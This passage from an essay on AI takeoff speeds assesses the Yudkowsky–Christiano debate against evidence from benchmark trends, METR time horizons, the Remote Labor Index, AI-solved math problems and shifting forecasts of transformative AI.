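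In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. That was enough for a gold medal, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so by the usual scoring rule the weight on his forecasts should double relative to Christiano's. If AI had failed, the relative weight on Christiano's forecasts would have grown by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to change the weights much less, because neither had thought about the question carefully.

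Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. It might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he didn't think it would be evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

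The gold medal came early, but an AI system had already reached the silver standard in July 2024. Christiano had given a bronze or silver about a 20% chance, higher than for a gold. The 2025 models also failed to solve the hardest problem, and he had said he would change his mind less if a model won gold without solving it. So the bet's outcome is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but weak evidence that the improvement came in leaps.

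### How often technologies jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano each chose historical examples that suited their argument. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky liked to cite nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano preferred ships, computers and chess programs, which improved gradually. There are enough possible comparisons for a debater to support almost any answer.

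In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts systematically looked for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the discovery in 1987 of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. However, the jumps occurred at a rate of roughly one per trend per thousand years, and Grace had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. For an ordinary technology, the chance of a century-sized jump in a particular decade is therefore probably below 1%.

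This base rate is less reassuring when applied to AI, because AI is improving so fast that a jump far too small for Grace to count can still leave everyone unprepared. Epoch AI estimates that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If a company had made that entire improvement in a single release, it would have equalled about two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Grace would not have counted it, because even the smaller jumps in the survey had to equal at least ten years of progress.

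### Benchmark scores and task lengths

By the standard of past trends, the index has been fairly continuous, with one clear break. It rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The index then jumped by nearly 5 points, based on Epoch AI's two fitted lines, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The larger change was in the rate of increase, which more than doubled.

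In November 2026 the index rose above the newer trend as well. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169. The trend value for that week was 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend but just inside the interval. Some of the gap may come from revisions to the scale, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and by November that model's score was 169. If the whole scale had moved up by 3 points since Epoch AI fitted the trend, the lead would shrink to under three months. One release a few months early is a small surprise, but several in a row would mean that the slope had changed again.

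The inputs have been smoother still, with none of the sudden hundredfold projects that Jones feared in 2020.

An average over many tests can hide jumps on single ones, much as a smooth loss curve can. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures to see how general the speedup was. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked which best predicted results from the following six months. On three of the measures, progress had clearly accelerated, and two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted best.

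In those tasks, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that setting in training. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks. The fourth measure also had only about a year of earlier data, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

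METR's time horizon for AI tasks is the most often cited example of steady exponential growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold a year. This growth looks explosive on an ordinary chart but is close to a straight line on a logarithmic one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the revised estimates show much faster growth since 2024, about tenfold a year. It predicts that the pace will drop again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, because developers can't keep expanding that share.

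Forecasters have underestimated progress even with a trend this regular. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, revisits forecasts made a month earlier, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks those forecasts seemed much too conservative.

The measure is becoming less reliable at long time horizons, where it matters most for takeoff. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The revised set has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are included. If AI jumped from doing day-long tasks to month-long ones, METR might know only that the time horizon had exceeded the range its tasks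 can measure.

### Freelance projects on two scales

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to economic output. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and the score is the share of projects where their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

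| Model | Date of release | Projects completed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | by October 2025 | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 16.1% | 1 to 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

Progress sped up from a little under 2 percentage points a month in the first interval to 5 in the second, but the odds of success grew by about 30% a month in both.

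The second scale is a better guide to underlying ability. If projects vary in difficulty and ability rises steadily, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and fastest around 50%, while the odds grow at a constant rate. Epoch AI uses such a curve to combine math benchmarks. But a freelancer who competes with AI loses work roughly in line with the success rate. The same progress can therefore reasonably be called smooth in terms of ability but sudden in its effect on jobs.

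Even the odds don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models of the early autumn, at about 21%. The jump from there to 41.3% in one release equals between three and four months of progress at the average rate.

If the odds kept growing by 30% a month, AI would go from completing 20% of these projects to completing 90% in a little over a year. Davidson's median for the step from 20% of all cognitive tasks to 100% was three years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the last tenth may be the hardest part and freelance projects leave out most of what employees do. The growth rate is also based on only three data points. Still, the index doesn't support forecasts that this step would take a decade.

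### The wave of solved problems in mathematics

Three years ago the leading models struggled with arithmetic. By 2025 they nearly matched the best high school math competitors, and a year later they were solving open problems on their own, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August OpenAI published results on ten more problems. The tokens needed to find them would have cost about $2,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The Riemann proof followed in November, sixteen months after the Olympiad gold.

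*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. At the earlier rate of less than one a year, 32 solutions amount to more than three decades of progress. This would easily pass Grace's ten-year threshold, and it is the only measure here on which the change was clearly discontinuous.

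Steady improvement in ability could partly explain the jump. Famous open problems are ones that good mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so none of them are easy for people. A steadily improving AI will solve none of them for years, because it can still only solve problems that people have already solved. Once it passes the best mathematicians, it can solve many of them almost at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the same effect with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

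That supports the view that ability improved continuously, but it also supports Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress on the right measure may offer little reassurance. People who tracked the Olympiad would have had about a year's warning, while those who tracked only the number of famous problems solved would have had almost none.

Counts of successes also leave out the failures. A contributor to Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's ten results came from a set of attempts with a success rate of at most 1–5%. By August, AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's collection, mostly among the less interesting ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but that the speedup is hard to measure. Submissions of new papers have doubled in some areas in under a year, but this does not show how much of the work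 is valuable.

The number of problems listed as solved can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website that tracks problems posed by Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but their status changed only when someone found or checked the existing solution.

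In computer security too, the easiest thing to count seems to have accelerated most. METR found that reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, but that reports in the more severe categories and the number of vulnerabilities attackers used rose less.

### Whether takeoff has begun

Someone could accept all these figures and still deny that they bear on takeoff speed, because the old debate was mostly about AI much more capable than anything that exists now. World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so by Christiano's test takeoff hasn't started. Progress could be steady up to human level and then jump just above it, and Yudkowsky never said that it would depart from the trend early.

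Others think takeoff has started, but in a form that nobody modeled. They expected AI to reach human level in most things at about the same time. Instead it became superhuman at parts of mathematics while still unable to replace an office worker. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models that topped the capabilities index in November didn't meet the standard of an Epoch employee either. A yes-or-no measure like this can stay at "no" through years of improvement and then change to "yes" with one release.

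If takeoff has started, or will within a year or two, the record fits Christiano's view poorly in one respect, because most of the economy still looks much as it did in 2020. A four-year doubling of world output would have to begin almost immediately to finish by the end of 2030. If AI surpassed people at everything around 2030 and quickly made output double in a year, without a four-year doubling first, that would be a fast takeoff by his definition, however straight the benchmark trends had been. It would be a slow takeoff only if the economy took several more years to respond.

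The benchmark record is better evidence against a different claim, that AI would remain a minor curiosity until somebody found the missing idea. Language models already do work that people pay for, and they improved at it step by step, with companies and researchers watching. Anyone who still expects a jump must expect it to begin above the level these systems have reached or, like Byrnes, to come from a different kind of system.

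### How forecasters moved

Nearly everyone's forecast dates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The median for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions sound similar, but their answers are 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much trust alone. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on compute gave dates in the 2030s.

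The results in mathematics shifted some people's forecasts further. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had been fairly skeptical of short timelines, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which puts the two milestones about two years apart.

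The researcher Ege Erdil had seen the same results and was much less swayed by them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On that forecast, there is an even chance that AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis will need more than 13 years to take over the rest of human work.

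Both forecasts are mainly about dates, but they imply very different speeds. Patel's forecast holds only if what happened in mathematics soon happens in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. The only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no acceleration is a reason to doubt this. But a program scores those tasks too, so the difference may come from what developers chose to train models on. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for Patel's forecast, because people judge whether a video or a floor plan is good enough to sell, and AI's score on it more than doubled between July and November.
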